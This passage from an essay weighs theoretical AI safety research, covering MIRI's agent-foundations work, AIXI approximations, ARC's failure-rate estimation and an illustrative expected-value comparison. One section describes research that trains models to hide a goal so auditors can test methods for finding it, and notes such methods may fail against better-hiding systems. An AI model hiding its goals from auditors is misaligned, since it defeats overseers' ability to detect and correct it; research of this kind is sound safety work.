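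Another commenter compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares replied that people could have said the same in the 1970s about expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others then showed how to replace many of those rules with probability theory. The commenter answered that expert systems still dominated most fields for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

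Soares also predicted in this discussion that a programmer who knew how to build a general AI would be able to explain how it models the world, rather than only being able to say that it was a big neural network that had trained for a long time. We can now partly check this prediction. Today's most capable systems are much closer to the second description, which suggests that developers didn't need the missing theory to make AI powerful. But Soares also warned that building powerful systems without understanding them is dangerous, and that warning now seems more relevant.

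Theory that ignores practical limits may also be useless until it is nearly complete. When a critic raised this in another early discussion, a MIRI researcher agreed that half-finished solutions would be worth having in case AI arrived early, but didn't know a good way to make them. The researcher suggested first designing a safe agent around Solomonoff induction, then asking whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. But a safety proof for the original agent might not apply to the deep learning version, because of the rare failures that Li and Teng describe.

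Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI a grant in 2016 but said it had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. A year later, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, gave his own view of one part of MIRI's agenda in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this part one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Dewey doubted that it would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build and found research on learning to reason from humans more promising, though he didn't consider his assessment final.

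A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes an argument for supporting the research anyway. Nobody knows which assumptions about future AI are correct, so it helps to have groups working from different ones, and no other group was exploring MIRI's combination of assumptions. This is a good reason to fund a few researchers, but not to ask most of the field to join them.

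In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default. In early 2024 it said it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Wyeth is also increasingly convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because he made poor predictions based on his earlier view of what language models couldn't do. He is moving from curiosity-driven theory towards more direct safety research. AIXI Labs thinks its safety methods could plausibly succeed only if there is slightly more time than that and alignment turns out to be easy.

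### Research that works with real networks

A team that works with existing models can often get results much sooner. For example, it can train a model to hide a goal, ask auditors to find it, and count how often they succeed. If a new auditing method doesn't help, the team can try another. But success on today's models doesn't show that the method would work on a system that could hide things better than the auditors could find them. AIXI Labs also warns that quick feedback and visible progress can tempt safety researchers to pursue them for their own sake.

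The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also works on theory, but it wants methods that run efficiently on real networks. It hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Random testing is bad at this when failures are rare. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights instead, without observing a failure, and then train the network until the estimate is low enough. A method like this might catch the kind of rare failure in Li and Teng's construction.

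ARC's main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we give each number up to 2^30 (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want to know the average score. We check 1,000 random numbers, and 520 of them score +1. The usual estimate of the average is 0.04. Under ARC's method, we first assume that the scores behave like independent coin flips, so our first estimate is zero. We then correct it only for the numbers we checked, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so this estimate is much closer to the true average than 0.04 is.

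If the assumption is wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC conjectures that any such failure would have an explanation, which someone could give the estimator as advice. For instance, if a trained network behaves very differently from a random one, something in its structure must account for the difference.

One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights, whereas the networks that matter for safety are trained. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it as advice, and it says continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". It also wants to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons,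 but nobody has managed to state this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

ARC plans to look for structure as it forms during training, because a finished network's weights could in principle hide it, just as cryptographers can hide how a program works. ARC thinks the right advice might be a series of programs that each produce the network, ranging from short and slow to long and fast. For AlphaZero, the game-playing system, the shortest program might contain only the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. This approach uses ideas from Kolmogorov complexity but doesn't try to approximate Solomonoff induction.

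### Could the research speed up AI?

A better approximation to Solomonoff induction would predict better, and developers could use it to make AI more capable before anyone knew how to make it safe. A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement called AIXI-like systems sociopathic by construction and asked what the lab would do if it discovered ways to improve them.

A member of AIXI Labs replied that this concern is "not entirely unfounded". Some people would say that researchers who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI, and Q Labs, the startup behind q0, wants to create AIXI. But the member thinks any useful alignment research carries this risk. They also argued that engineers usually develop new capabilities before theorists explain them.

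The history of approximations to AIXI mostly supports this. Neural networks overtook the Monte Carlo agent and its successors on Atari games without using AIXI, and most of q0's improvement in data efficiency came from ordinary ensembling. But theory can also affect what people decide to build, even if nobody runs it. According to the 2015 MIRI post, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. Legg had worked with Hutter on theoretical measures of intelligence.

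Researchers disagree about how to handle this risk. Kosoy gives deep learning theory low priority, partly because it already gets a lot of attention and partly because a breakthrough could greatly affect capabilities. AIXI Labs is more willing to publish openly than MIRI was, largely because it doesn't expect its work to have time to speed up AI. But research that is too slow to affect capabilities may also be too slow to produce a safety method. AIXI Labs' reasoning works better for its plan to persuade scientists of the risks, which might not require a finished theory.

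### An illustrative comparison

We can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

net value = (chance of success × chance of carrying over × chance of arriving in time × benefit) − expected harm from faster capabilities.

Success means the researchers solve the problem they set themselves, and carrying over means the solution works for real AI systems. The numbers below are illustrative. A benefit of 100 points is the value of a theory that would let people build safe superintelligence.

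| | Theory of ideal agents | Better approximations | Tractable safety project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of carrying over | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of arriving in time | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Benefit if all three happen | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected benefit | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Net value | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Better approximations have a lower expected benefit than theory because a better predictor doesn't determine an agent's goals. Their expected harm is higher because companies could use them directly.

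Work on the theory is worth as much as doing nothing if its chances of succeeding, carrying over, and arriving in time multiply to 0.5%, a third of the value in the table. To match the tractable project, they have to multiply to 2.5%. Raising the chance of success to 33%, the chance of carrying over to 42%, or the chance of arriving in time to 50% would be enough on its own.

The next table changes one number at a time, from a pessimist's estimate to an optimist's, and leaves the others as they were.

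| What people disagree about | Pessimist | Optimist | Net value of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| Chance of carrying over | 2% | 60% | −0.38 to 3.1 |
| Chance of arriving in time | 5% | 60% | −0.25 to 2.5 |
| Expected harm | 2 points | 0.1 points | −0.5 to 1.4 |

The answer depends most on how likely the theory is to carry over to trained agents. Estimates vary widely because AIXI Labs and its critics disagree about whether those agents will come to resemble AIXI. If the optimist's estimate were 40% instead of 60%, timing would matter more than this probability. Expected harm can make the theory worse than doing nothing, but even with no harm, the theory would be worth only 1.5 points, less than the tractable project.

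The formula also assumes that a theory is worthless unless everything works. Suppose there is a separate 10% chance that the research produces a less ambitious result worth 10 points, such as a convincing demonstration of a risk. This adds 1 point, enough for the theory to tie with the tractable project. So the answer to the disputed question of whether unfinished theory is useless could decide the comparison by itself.

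The three chances also depend on each other. If superintelligence is further away, theorists have more time to finish, but developers also have more time to switch to a kind of AI that the theory doesn't cover. The values are for adding one more researcher, so they would fall as more people worked on a problem.

### AI systems that prove theorems

AI could make theoretical research much faster. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists more ambitious examples, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. Many of these were formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The paper also conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million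 today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

Suppose this help doubles the theory's chance of success to 40% and its chance of arriving in time to 60%. The expected benefit then rises from 1.5 to 6 points, and if the expected harm also doubles, the net value is 5. The tractable project would be worth slightly less, 4.6 points, even if AI made it certain to succeed and finish in time, because its results would still have a 50% chance of not carrying over.

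But AI may speed up AI development as much as it speeds up theory, in which case the theory is no more likely to be finished before superintelligence.

Proofs also do little to raise the chance that a theory carries over to trained networks. If that chance is 5% instead of 25%, the theory's net value is only 0.2 points, even with all the help from AI. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a trained network meets them. Cohen and Hutter's proof about the pessimistic agent would pass such a check, for example, even though it can require a threshold far too close to 1 to be practical. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, already describe universal AI as theoretically well understood. Researchers have much less evidence about whether trained systems resemble it.

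A reviewer of Kosoy's agenda thinks that automation makes such agendas more valuable, because someone has to decide what large numbers of automated researchers should work on. Soares and Fallenstein made a related point in 2014. They thought people might be able to ask an AI for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because probability theory already defines the ideal. Without that theory, it would have been much harder to ask an AI for good ways to revise beliefs.

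By that standard, approximating Solomonoff induction is one of the easier parts of the field to delegate. The target already has an exact definition, and log loss gives a direct way to compare two attempts on the same data. Defining a safe agent is much harder to delegate, as is deciding which experiments would show that a theory applies to real systems. Those tasks are better uses of alignment researchers' time now, especially since better approximations could also speed up AI development.
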